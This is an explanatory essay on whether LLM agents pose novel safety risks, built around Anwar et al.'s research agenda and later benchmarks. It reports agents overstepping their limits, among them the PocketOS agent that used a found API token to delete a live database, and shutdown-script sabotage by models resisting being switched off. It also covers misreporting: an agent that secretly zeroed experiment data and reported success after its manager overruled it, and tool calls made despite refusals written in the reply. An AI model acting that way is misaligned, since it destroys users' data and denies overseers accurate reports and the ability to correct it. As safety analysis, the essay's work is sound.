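# Do LLM Agents Pose New Risks? The Argument of Anwar et al.

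## What the paper claims and how the argument runs

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. In a chatbot, the model writes a reply and waits for the next message. An LLM agent is an LLM that also plans and takes actions towards a task. It can search the web, edit files or run code, read the result, and use it to choose its next action. The harness, or scaffolding, is the software that gives the model context, runs its tool calls and returns the results.

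Usman Anwar and some forty co-authors (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, argue that LLM agents bring safety problems that chatbots do not. They posted the paper as a preprint in April 2024, and the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research published it that September. It is a research agenda that names 18 challenges, which concern either the scientific understanding of LLMs, the methods for developing and deploying them, or their place in society. It lists more than 200 questions for researchers, each meant to be about the size of a thesis. The challenge about agents, "Agentic LLMs Pose Novel Risks", takes up about four pages.

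Anwar et al. call a system aligned if it is trying to behave as its developer intends, and safe if it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harm. A perfectly aligned system could still be very dangerous if its developer had bad intentions. Assurance is their term for any way of providing evidence that a system is safe or aligned, such as behavioural tests, explanations of the model's internal processing or responsible development practices.

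Programming shows the difference between a chatbot and an agent most plainly. A simple coding assistant suggests lines of code, and nothing happens until the programmer runs them. GPT-Engineer, a 2023 tool that Anwar and colleagues use as their example, takes a coding task, writes the code and executes it. Running code is then one of the agent's affordances, the things that its setup enables it to do, such as browsing the web or deleting files. (Usage varies: Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, call such actions "capabilities" and keep "affordance" for whatever in the surroundings makes them possible.)

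### The argument in premises

Anwar and colleagues do not number their premises, but the argument comes to this:

1. Compared with chatbots, agents have more autonomy, less direct human supervision, longer tasks and more tools.
2. Each of these features opens a route to harm, or widens one that already exists.
3. Researchers understand these routes poorly, and safety measures built for chatbots may not cover them.

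Anwar et al. therefore conclude that agents need research of their own, but they are inconsistent about how likely agents are to pose novel risks: "may" in the overview table, "likely" in the main text, and "will" in the closing box. "Likely" seems the fair reading, because they concede in the same box that present understanding of the risks and their likelihoods is "quite poor".

Five sub-claims support the second premise. Agents may be lifelong learners, whose behaviour changes during use through their context and stored memory, and these changes could give them dangerous abilities or undo their alignment. Instructions in ordinary language leave things out, so an agent may complete its task but damage something the user never thought to mention. Pursuing a goal can encourage deception, self-preservation and power-seeking. Oversight is hard because people cannot check everything, and a misaligned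 agent may try to evade its monitor (an automated check that reviews its actions or reasoning and can flag or block them). Finally, every new affordance widens the range of things a failure can damage and may allow new kinds of failure.

In each of these cases, the same mistake does more harm when the model can act on it. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, point out that a person can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, but an agent with access to a bank account or a clinical workflow may turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse.

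The first premise has held up well. Anwar and colleagues wrote when LLMs were used mainly for search and chat, and they granted that this reactive use limited the danger. OpenAI then called 2025 the "year of the AI agent", and as Khoo and colleagues recount, the major AI companies launched agents that write code and browse the web by themselves. By September 2026, Syed and colleagues had made it part of their definition of an agentic system that it acts far more often than a human checks it. Agents also run unattended for longer than they used to.

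Still, the premise describes a tendency, since an agent has rather little autonomy if its user approves every command. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treat agency as a matter of degree and name four signs of it: how much the instructions leave the method open, how directly the system affects the world without a human intervening, how much it behaves as if it were pursuing a measurable objective, and how far ahead it plans. In their example of a literature review, someone using a search engine types the queries, picks the papers and writes the document. A more agentic system takes the topic and does the rest, so the user no longer chooses the papers and is no longer able to.

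The third premise amounts to a prediction, and two groups have since tested it. In 2024 developers mostly judged safety by harmlessness, which human raters assessed by reading a model's replies. Anwar and colleagues noted that this measure came from work on assistants and might not suit agents. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, mock tools in regulated fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals, then tried to talk them into forbidden actions. All six sometimes refused in the written reply but made the forbidden tool call anyway. One model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols while it was querying and exporting the protected data. A rater who saw only the reply would have judged it harmless. Even when the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions to the model, included explicit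 safety instructions, there were 219 such cases, a few per cent of those runs.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matched versions of each harmful request, in plain chat and with tools, and looked only at requests the model had refused in chat. Their harness was just a list of tools in the model's context, with no planner or memory. With tools and ordinary wording, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) of the refused requests ended in an unsafe tool call. The models were small and mid-sized, and the tool versions of the requests named particular tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. A safety reminder in the system prompt lowered the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

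The same group also studied a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals. It weakened in four of the five models when tools were present. Restoring it to its chat level prevented only some of the unsafe calls, and it did so mostly because the model stopped using tools at all. The failure is therefore only partly explained so far, although anyone can reproduce it.

Gaps in safety training may be part of the cause. Anthropic wrote on its Alignment Science Blog that such gaps were mostly to blame when its Claude models misbehaved in tests that cast them as agents. At the time of Claude 4, the vast majority of the relevant training data was ordinary chat with no tool use. On this evidence, the third premise holds a little more firmly than its "may" suggests. Syed and colleagues think that chatbot methods such as output filters, content moderation and training on human feedback still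 matter for agents but are not enough on their own.

### How errors add up over a long task

Of all the features in the first premise, longer tasks lend themselves best to arithmetic. Suppose that an agent has a 0.1% chance of a serious error at each step, and that errors are independent, meaning that how one step went tells you nothing about the next. The chance of at least one serious error in N steps is then

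1 − 0.999^N

which gives 1% over 10 steps, about 10% over 100 steps and about 63% over 1,000. The 0.1% is an invented figure. The pattern survives other choices, though: an error rate that hardly anyone would notice in a chat makes trouble probable in a long run.

The formula is also encouraging, because a small gain in accuracy per step allows much longer tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same assumptions to calculate how long a task can get before success falls below a chosen level. If each step succeeds with probability p and the whole task must succeed with probability s, the longest task has ln s / ln p steps. For even odds of success, 99% accuracy per step allows about 69 steps and 99.9% allows about 693. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, describes this as a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's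 work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. He calls the evidence for a constant failure rate merely suggestive, and recommends the model partly as a baseline for detecting departures from it.

Agents are more likely to make a mistake when the previous step was also wrong. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), software-engineering agents got the next step wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For agents operating a computer, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. An agent that has misread the problem bases its later steps on the misreading. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports similar evidence. The model Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. If errors were independent, it would be expected to complete 33% of tasks about four times as long, but it completed 22%. Some of this may come from the tasks themselves.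 *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cautions that errors do not occur at random, and that a hard task will produce both the first mistake and the second without one having caused the other.

The effect of clustering on the 63% depends on what the 0.1% measures. If it is the chance of a first error at each step of a run that has had none so far, the 63% still holds, but more errors follow the first than if errors were independent. If it is an average over all steps, clustering lowers the 63%. For example, if errors always came in pairs, a pair would occur once in 2,000 steps on average, and only about 39% of 1,000-step runs would contain any errors. Clustering fits the account in *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, in which runs tend either to go well or to fail badly, for reasons nobody can yet reliably predict.

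Recovery affects the total risk more than anything else. The model in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* has separate rates for errors entering, for the agent repairing them (r), and for unrepaired errors becoming failures (b). An error then ends in failure with probability b / (b + r). If the agent repairs nine errors in ten before they do harm, the 0.1% risk per step in the example becomes 0.01%, and the risk over 1,000 steps drops from 63% to about 10%. The same study discusses 2,518 recorded runs, in which agents seldom noticed when they had gone wrong and often did not get back on track afterwards. An agent can rewrite a bad function, but some mistakes, such as sending the wrong email, can't be undone.

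All these measurements count failed tasks, and a failed task usually harms nobody. They support the claim that long tasks are fragile, but how often that fragility causes harm depends on what the agent had permission to access.

### What "novel" can mean

"Novel" is the word in the claim most open to doubt. It could mean that no earlier AI system posed these risks. It could mean that the risks are new for language models, though older AI agents posed them and chatbots did not. Or it could mean only that they are familiar chatbot problems with worse consequences.

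Anwar and colleagues' own citations show that much of the section covers risks that are not new in kind. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, produced agents well before language models did. Those agents already caused side effects (unwanted changes made while carrying out a task) and engaged in reward hacking (scoring well on a measure while failing at what it stood for). Anwar and colleagues cite work on side effects going back to 2016 and note that researchers have historically studied the problem in reinforcement learning. Chan and colleagues retell the standard example of reward hacking, in which a program playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners left the course and circled forever because circling scored points.

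That paper by Chan and colleagues is also the only citation for the sentence that calls the challenges novel, and it supports the claim of novelty less than one would expect. They do argue that agency brings harms distinct from ordinary bugs, but they describe their work as a continuation of research on automated decision-making and call reward hacking a common problem. The harms they warn of are mostly slow and social, such as a single pricing algorithm raising rents across a country, or people losing power or a few gaining too much of it. The paper is a forecast about algorithmic systems in general, written in early 2023, when there were few LLM agents to observe. It is also not quite independent, since its acknowledgements thank Usman Anwar for his comments.

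"New for language models" fits the text best. A chatbot that only writes replies cannot delete the wrong files. There is also reason to expect that the old remedies will not carry over unchanged. In the agenda's next section, Anwar and colleagues note that LLM agents, unlike those in multi-agent reinforcement learning, have no explicit objective function, are far larger, and learn mainly from human-written text. They conclude that it is unclear how far findings from that field transfer to LLM agents.

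Anwar et al. also use the "larger in scale" reading throughout the section, wherever they write that agents might exacerbate or amplify a problem. Others have since separated the two readings. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) sorts failures into novel ones, unique to agents, such as breakdowns in the messages between several agents, and existing ones, such as bias and hallucination, that become more important when a system acts. Microsoft's own testers call that first version "largely forward-looking" in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026). A US government request for information in the Federal Register (2026) similarly separates risks that agents share with other software from novel ones that come from the model inside.

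The closest thing to a published objection is Botti's *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025). Botti complains that "agentic AI" is a new label for intelligent agents, which computer scientists had defined by the mid-1990s as systems that act autonomously and flexibly to meet their design objectives. He argues that treating the subject as new wastes decades of work on coordination, trust and communication between agents. He is criticizing the whole field's vocabulary, and he does not dispute that LLM agents carry risks. But his complaint bears on the conclusion that agents need their own research, because some of that research may already exist.

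The argument can hold even if the risks are not "novel" in the strongest sense. They just have to be new enough that existing safety work on language models misses some of them, and the refusal experiments show that happening. If agents only enlarged the risks of chatbots, a model that had properly learned to refuse in chat should also refuse when it has tools. Botti's point matters for remedies, because a problem can be new to language models and still have a thirty-year-old literature worth reading first.

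### The six research questions

Anwar and colleagues close with six questions, numbers 48 to 53 in the agenda's running list. In paraphrase:

- **48.** What allows agents to improve during use, how far do current LLMs have this ability, and how can developers turn it up or down?
- **49.** How can agents cope better with incomplete instructions, and act more cautiously when they are unsure or the stakes are high?
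- **50.** How can researchers measure agents' tendencies towards deception, power-seeking and self-preservation, trace where these come from, and change training to reduce them?
- **51.** How can developers build more robust monitors for agents?
- **52.** How should they evaluate those monitors, and what model of the threat would expose the weak points?
- **53.** What safety problems come with different affordances, and how can anyone assure that a particular affordance is safe to give to an agent?

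## Incomplete instructions and powerful tools

An instruction is underspecified when it leaves out something the agent needs to know to act as the user wants. For example, a user who asks an agent to "handle" a payment request might want the agent to pay it, reject it or ask first. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) uses this example and distinguishes underspecification from ambiguity. Ambiguity depends on the wording, while underspecification also depends on what other information the agent has. The same request would be clear enough to an agent with a standing rule to pay that person's bills.

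Users are especially likely to leave out what should stay the same, because a full list would be endless. Someone who asks for a tidier folder rarely adds that the agent must keep the tax records and leave the backups and the email account alone. Anwar and colleagues call this the frame problem, a name from early AI research, where the problem was describing an action in logic without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. If the agent deletes the tax records while tidying the folder, it has completed its task but caused a side effect.

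How much harm a wrong guess does depends on what the agent can do. Anwar and colleagues list abilities that go far beyond deleting files, such as moving physical objects, building new tools, and creating and instructing copies of the agent. Incomplete instructions and powerful tools tend to occur together in practice, though Anwar and colleagues treat them as separate problems.

### The PocketOS deletion

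On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was working in staging, a test version of the software, when it hit a problem with a credential. In an unrelated file it found an API token, a digital key that lets one program send commands to another. It used the token to delete the storage volume that held the live data at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds. Some rental firms could not find the records of customers who were arriving to pick up their cars.

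Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of the incident in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database; it treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something else. Several details of Railway's system made the mistake worse. The token the agent used gave access to everything in the customer's account. Narrower tokens existed, but Railway's setup process did not make it obvious which to choose. Users who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, whereas a deletion through the API took effect at once and made the backups look unavailable. Railway recovered the data and has since given the API the same 48-hour delay. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, faults Railway's setup, but he and Railway agree on what the agent did.

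Missing instructions explain only part of the case, because Crane had configured explicit safety rules. Gizmodo reported that they apparently included one against guessing and one against destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code. The git rule did not cover the deletion, which did not go through git. The frame problem would lead one to expect this kind of gap, since whoever wrote the rule had a different accident in mind. The rule against guessing did apply, and the agent broke it. Afterwards the agent wrote that it had guessed and should have asked first. That is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model asked to explain a disaster can produce a plausible confession whatever the cause.

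### Testing agents on vague instructions

Anwar and colleagues' main evidence on this point was ToolEmu, a 2023 test by Yangjun Ruan and colleagues in which a language model imitates the agent's tools. When the agent makes a call, for example to transfer money, the imitating model writes a result that the real tool might have returned. Researchers can therefore test risky situations without endangering real bank accounts or spending a long time building a safe copy of every tool. Ruan and colleagues found that the agents of the time filled gaps in their instructions with unwarranted assumptions and took risky actions as a result.

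Anwar and colleagues accept this result but doubt that an imitation is faithful enough to reveal every risk. In the PocketOS case, much of the harm came from a small detail of Railway's API, which deleted volumes immediately while the website waited 48 hours. A model imitating the API would have had to guess whether it deleted volumes immediately or waited.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, used real tools where possible and programmed substitutes elsewhere. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, covers releasing and running software, including tasks such as deleting old branches of code, rolling back releases and silencing alerts. It has 69 task families, each based on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the documented behaviour of a tool. For each family, the researchers wrote one complete instruction, then varied how clearly it stated the intended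 action (four levels), how exactly it identified the target (four levels), and whether the action would affect a contained system or a shared or live one (two levels), giving 32 versions per family and 2,208 prompts in all. The environment and the correct action were the same in all 32 versions, so any systematic difference in behaviour comes from the wording.

They tested five pairings of model and harness. Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4 each ran in the OpenCode harness, and the first two also ran in their makers' harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. The agents worked in isolated containers and could act without confirmation. A program compared the state of the system before and after each run. It recorded a safe success if the agent did what was intended and nothing more, and a violation if the agent changed the wrong object, went further than the task required, or both.

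Agents crossed at least one of these boundaries in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where they acted, depending on the pairing. (The paper's abstract gives these figures as shares of all runs, but the range over all runs is 27.0% to 46.3%.) When Haiku in Claude Code acted, its guesses were no better than DeepSeek-v4's, since both crossed a boundary about 56% of the time. DeepSeek-v4 did more damage overall because it acted in 83% of its runs, compared with about 48% for Haiku.

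Pooled over the five pairings, the effect of each change in wording was as follows:

| Change in the instruction | Runs in which agents acted | Safe successes among those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Target: exact name → vague reference | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% |
| Intended action: explicit → vague | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% |
| Possible damage: contained → shared or live system | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% |

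Part of the fall from 67.9% to 8.6% comes from the test's design, because a phrase like "the old one" fits several objects and an agent that picks one of them will often be wrong. Agents still acted in 59.5% of those runs, which is more worrying. In the logs, they inferred a plausible target from whatever was nearby and went ahead without checking.

The figures for possible damage bear most directly on the argument about tools. A careful engineer slows down before touching a live system, but the agents acted almost as often on a live system as on a contained one. The test had only two levels of possible damage, so this manipulation was weaker than the others, but the rate barely changed in any of the five pairings.

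How often the agents overreached also depended on what they were changing. On tasks about a single object, such as one branch or one build file, they exceeded the necessary scope in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs, depending on the category. On shared systems, the rate was 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring. A small edit to a routing rule or quota can affect every service that relies on it, including services the user never mentioned. Ji and colleagues describe the infrastructure figure as a trend because it rests on few tasks. They also count only one action per task as correct, so a defensible alternative may be scored as a violation. Most of the models were small, and a real deployment might have required human approval. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that affordances widen the damage from a mistake.

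### Rules that nobody stated

The information missing from UnderSpecBench was mostly about what to do and where. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also removed the rules about what not to do. The researchers adapted 48 tasks from two existing benchmarks and wrote each in seven versions: one complete, and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either vague or missing. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. The researchers scored task completion and compliance with the constraints separately.

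With complete instructions, the agents finished the task in 77.0% of runs and complied with the constraints in 98.7%. Removing the goal cut completion to 13.8%, but compliance stayed above 90%. Removing the constraints instead left completion at 77.5% but cut compliance to 4.7%, and no run both finished the task and respected the constraints. A missing constraint is therefore harder for the user to notice than a missing goal, because the agent still finishes the task and the work looks fine.

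Huang and colleagues removed rules from the instructions but still scored the agents on them, so the 4.7% reflects the effect of leaving rules out rather than disobedience. In one scheduling task, for example, the incomplete version omits a ban on access to certain material. The 98.7% suggests that these agents nearly always followed the constraints when they knew them. The low score also depends on the test environments, which contained restricted tools that could reach protected information or break a task's rules. Without such tools, the missing rules would have mattered much less.

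Users can therefore prevent many violations by stating the rules and naming the exact target. They could also specify the method, although Anwar and colleagues point out that this rules out inventive solutions as well as unpleasant surprises. But no user can state every rule, for the same reason that nobody lists everything that must stay unchanged.

### Acting cautiously

Anwar and colleagues suggest answers to question 49, on coping with incomplete instructions, that come largely from reinforcement learning. An agent could stop and ask, or prefer actions with a tolerable worst case. It could also be penalized for changing its environment too much, or learn people's preferences from demonstrations and from how they have arranged their surroundings.

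A small example shows what preferring a tolerable worst case means. Suppose that acting at once gains 10 with 95% probability and loses 20 otherwise. The mean is

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5

Asking first takes some of the user's time and always yields 8. An agent that maximises the mean will act without asking. Conditional value at risk, one of the criteria that Anwar and colleagues mention, averages only the worst outcomes, for instance the worst 10%. If the agent acts, half of that 10% are losses of 20 and half are ordinary gains of 10, so the average is −5. If it asks, the average is still 8, so an agent that maximises this average will ask.

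The same calculation works for other probabilities of error. If p is the probability that acting goes wrong (up to 10%), the mean is 10 − 30p and the average of the worst tenth is 10 − 300p. With these numbers, the agent that maximises the mean asks once p exceeds about 6.7%, while the cautious agent asks once p exceeds about 0.67%, a tenth of that threshold.

This only helps if the agent's estimate of p is reasonably accurate. An agent that wrongly puts its chance of error at 0.5% will act under either rule. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, found that GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five sets of tasks he used. The average gap between its stated confidence and its actual success rate ranged from 24 to 66 percentage points.

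The agent also has to know how much it stands to lose. If the possible loss in the example is 2,000 instead of 20, the mean payoff from acting falls to −90.5, and even an agent that maximises the mean will ask. So when the stakes are very high, an agent has to recognise them but doesn't need to be especially averse to risk. UnderSpecBench suggests that current agents often fail to recognise the stakes, or recognise them and fail to act accordingly.

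Penalising impact is the most direct answer to the frame problem, because nobody has to list what must stay the same. One version, attainable utility preservation, penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing. Deleting a database would incur a large penalty, since it rules out nearly everything anyone might want to do with the data. But users often want large or permanent changes, and the penalty applies to those too. The method also requires numerical values for the other goals, which a reinforcement learning agent can learn but an LLM agent does not normally have.

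The obvious substitute is to tell the LLM agent in its prompt to keep its impact small. Anwar and colleagues consider it unclear how well this works in unfamiliar situations. PocketOS had similar rules and they did not prevent the deletion, though one incident isn't enough to tell how often such rules help.

### When agents ask

An LLM agent can ask the user for clarification in ordinary language, an advantage over most earlier systems, but how often agents do so varies widely. In UnderSpecBench, Haiku asked in 38% to 45% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in its own harness and 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness makes asking an explicit option.

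The agents asked questions more often as the target became vaguer, but the amount of possible damage made little difference. Ji and colleagues' explanation is that a vague target gives an agent something specific to ask. If it sees three old branches, for example, it can ask which one the user means. Knowing that an action is dangerous doesn't suggest a question as readily.

Matsnev had the model rate its confidence in its next action at each step and, separately, how incomplete the request seemed. If the request seemed incomplete enough, the agent had to ask for clarification. Across five models, this identified incomplete requests better than a single confidence score did, but average task success was slightly lower, at 27.0% compared with 28.6% for the simplest method.

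With this method, GPT-5.1 caught about half of the incomplete household tasks but only about a tenth of the incomplete shopping requests. "Put a mug somewhere" obviously leaves out the location, but a request for a shirt below a certain price seems complete even if the user wanted a black one. GLM-4.7 caught 83% of the incomplete shopping requests, so the gaps were detectable.

It also matters when an agent asks for clarification. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate model to ask questions on the agent's behalf. Each question is rewarded by how much the answer raises the model's estimated probability of the user's true goal. This improved task success by 3.7% while adding only 0.3 steps on average. However, the system asks its question after a tool call has returned a result. This works when a search finds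 nothing, but it is too late to prevent a mistaken deletion.

In AM-Bench, asking questions helps agents least when the instructions leave out constraints. Huang and colleagues estimated the value of an answer without answering the agents' questions. They replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete instructions. This method is generous because it assumes that any question would have recovered all the missing information. By this estimate, success on tasks with a missing goal rises from 12.5% to 36.6%, while compliance on tasks with missing constraints rises only from 4.7% to 9.4%.

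The estimate is so low because the agents rarely asked in those runs, and they had little reason to. An agent without a goal can't tell what to produce, but an agent that is missing a rule can still open the file, use the tool and finish the job. It would ask whether it may read the file only if it already suspected that someone might object. General knowledge is sometimes enough to make it suspect this, since most people would hesitate before using a password they had found by accident. But the agent may see nothing that hints at a rule specific to one company.

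### Limiting what the tools can do

A check outside the agent does not depend on the agent noticing its own uncertainty. She and colleagues built one that examines each tool call before it runs. It looks for evidence in the request, the tool's documentation and the earlier steps that the tool and its settings are right, and that the request has no other plausible reading. Its error rate on misaligned actions was 2.1% on one benchmark and 18.7% on another, compared with 44.3% and 32.4% for simply asking a language model to judge the action. It also interrupted only 13.0% of the runs in which the agent was completing its task successfully, compared with 31.2%.

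Such a check could have stopped the PocketOS deletion, since a credential problem in staging gave no reason to delete a live volume. It helps less with unstated rules, because an action can follow from the request and still break a rule that isn't in the agent's context.

Restrictions on the tools work even then. Railway's 48-hour delay gives people time to undo a mistaken deletion, whatever the agent believed when it made the call. A token limited to staging would have kept the agent from reaching the live database. Ji and colleagues similarly recommend that the operating system block the most destructive commands or require outside confirmation, and that a person approve changes to shared systems. However, users tend to approve most of the prompts they see.

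In Question 53, Anwar and colleagues ask which affordances are safe to give an agent and how risk grows with their number and variety. In UnderSpecBench, shared systems were far riskier than single objects, which partly answers the question about variety. The risk from combinations is harder to assess. The PocketOS agent could read files and run commands, which are ordinary permissions for a coding agent. Combined with a key that someone had left in a file, these permissions let it delete the company's live data. A review of each permission by itself could easily have missed that risk.

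## Wrong goals and harmful ways of pursuing goals

An agent that misreads an incomplete instruction is still trying to do what the user wants. Anwar and colleagues also worry about agents that pursue the wrong goal, or pursue the right one by unacceptable means. They discuss these worries in two parts of their argument, on lifelong learning and goal-directedness.

### Two ways to learn the wrong goal

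Skalse and colleagues (2022) define reward hacking in terms of two measures. The true reward is what the designers care about, and the proxy reward is what they measure in its place. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J is the average total reward that a policy earns. The proxy is hackable if the agent could switch from some policy π to another policy π′ such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) but J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

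For example, suppose developers want a program that works, and judge this by how many of ten tests it passes. A program that handles most real inputs correctly might pass eight, while one that only looks up the ten expected answers passes all ten but handles no other inputs. Switching to the lookup table raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every proxy is hackable in this sense if the agent can adopt any policy, including ones that choose actions at random. The only exceptions are proxies that rank policies exactly as the true reward does, and trivial cases where one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. But the definition only concerns what is possible, and whether training leads to the bad policy depends on how easy that policy is to find.

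Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is correct. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the end, still avoiding obstacles skilfully. They had learned to go right, which in training had earned the same reward as going to the coin.

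A coding task can show how reward hacking and goal misgeneralization differ from an incomplete instruction. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a billing program that calculates late fees wrongly. The agent might fix the fees but also change the layout of the invoices, which customers' software relies on. One more sentence in the request would have prevented that. Or the agent might write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected fees. If training rewarded passing tests, this is reward hacking, and the remedy is a better measure of success. Suppose instead that the developers rewarded only correct fees, but all the tests in training were correct too. The agent could have learned to satisfy tests, just as the CoinRun agents learned to go right. Given a faulty test, it would then change correct code to produce the wrong fee. This is goal misgeneralization, and training with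 some faulty tests might have prevented it.

Anwar and colleagues mention both mechanisms in one sentence, as ways an agent might come to pursue misaligned goals, but say little about how either applies to agents. For instance, they don't explain what reward hacking would look like in an agent that learns from its own notes and receives no numerical reward.

### Learning after release

An agent can change during use even if its weights, the numbers that training sets inside the model, stay fixed. It adapts to its context, including corrections from users, results from tools and its own earlier reasoning. Many harnesses also save notes or past solutions and put the relevant ones back into the context, so lessons carry over from one task to the next. Further training changes the agent more fundamentally because it alters the weights themselves.

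In 2024 it was unclear how much agents learned in these ways, which is why this is the subject of question 48. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and stores the skills it develops, got much worse when its makers replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. This may have been because GPT-4 was better at learning from feedback, or just because it was a better model in general.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested how such learning affects safety. They had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of ordinary software problems and write notes on strategies from its experience, then asked it for harmful code. With the notes, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat the notes as references and decide for itself raised the refusal rate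 to only 66.9%.

The same group also found reward hacking in agents whose weights never changed. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback on them. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 repeated actions that had scored well before, even though this went against the interests of the user or the business. Without this memory, none of the models did so. In a longer simulation, a customer service agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then gave an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It soon began offering refunds too freely, with the rating serving as a proxy reward.

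Further training reduced safety more gradually. Every model Shao and colleagues tested became less safe after training itself on tasks it had created. Extra safety training then raised one model's score from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below its original score.

In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave nine models a mixture of sound and misleading memories and asked them related questions over three rounds. In some runs, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and criticised caution. By the third round, GPT-5 gave unsafe advice in 78% of cases with this feedback and 59% without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 55% to 67% with these mixed memories and 21% to 32% with no memory.

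Memory made much less difference when the models had to use tools. In the third round, Qwen3-32B behaved unsafely in 89.2% of those cases both with memory and without it. Xie and colleagues blame memory for much of the danger. Their results support this for advice but hardly for tool use, which is the defining feature of an agent. The coding experiment is better evidence for the worry about lifelong learning, because the agent wrote its own notes during normal work. How often this happens in everyday use is unknown.

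### Does pursuing a goal encourage bad behaviour?

Anwar and colleagues claim that goal-directedness can cause deception, self-preservation and power-seeking. The usual reasoning is that these behaviors help with almost any goal. An agent can't finish its task after someone switches it off, it can do more with more money and access, and people can't object to what it hides from them.

Suppose that finishing the task is worth 1 to the agent, and that someone will shut the agent down first with probability q. Leaving the off switch alone is worth 1 − q on average. Disabling it is worth 1 − c, where c is the weight the agent gives to not interfering. The agent disables the switch whenever c is less than q. So nearly any goal creates an incentive to disable the switch, but training and instructions can outweigh that incentive by raising c.

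In 2024 there was little evidence from LLM agents. Pan and colleagues had found agents seeking power in text adventure games, and Scheurer and colleagues had found that a GPT-4 agent in a simulated trading firm acted on an illegal tip and then hid this from its manager.

Summerfield and colleagues (2025) criticise this style of research in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They argue that work on AI "scheming" repeats the faults of attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, in which researchers relied on striking anecdotes, attributed human traits to the animals and lacked a clear theory.

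In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, tested a well-known result from Palisade Research, in which models disabled a script that would have shut down their computer before they finished a set of maths problems. The original instructions did not make clear whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda stated that allowing the shutdown took priority, which raised c in the calculation, the resistance disappeared.

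Palisade later reported that several models, including Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown even when the instructions explicitly forbade it. Anwar et al.'s claim doesn't require an agent to care about survival, so a model that disables an off switch to finish its maths is a fairly good example of what they describe, even if a clearer prompt would have stopped it.

Newer experiments only partly address Summerfield and colleagues' objections. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched simulated workplaces for serious failures. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent at an AI company and objected to an experiment that would have changed a model's ability to report on itself. After its manager overruled it, the agent secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported a successful run. It admitted the change only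 when asked directly.

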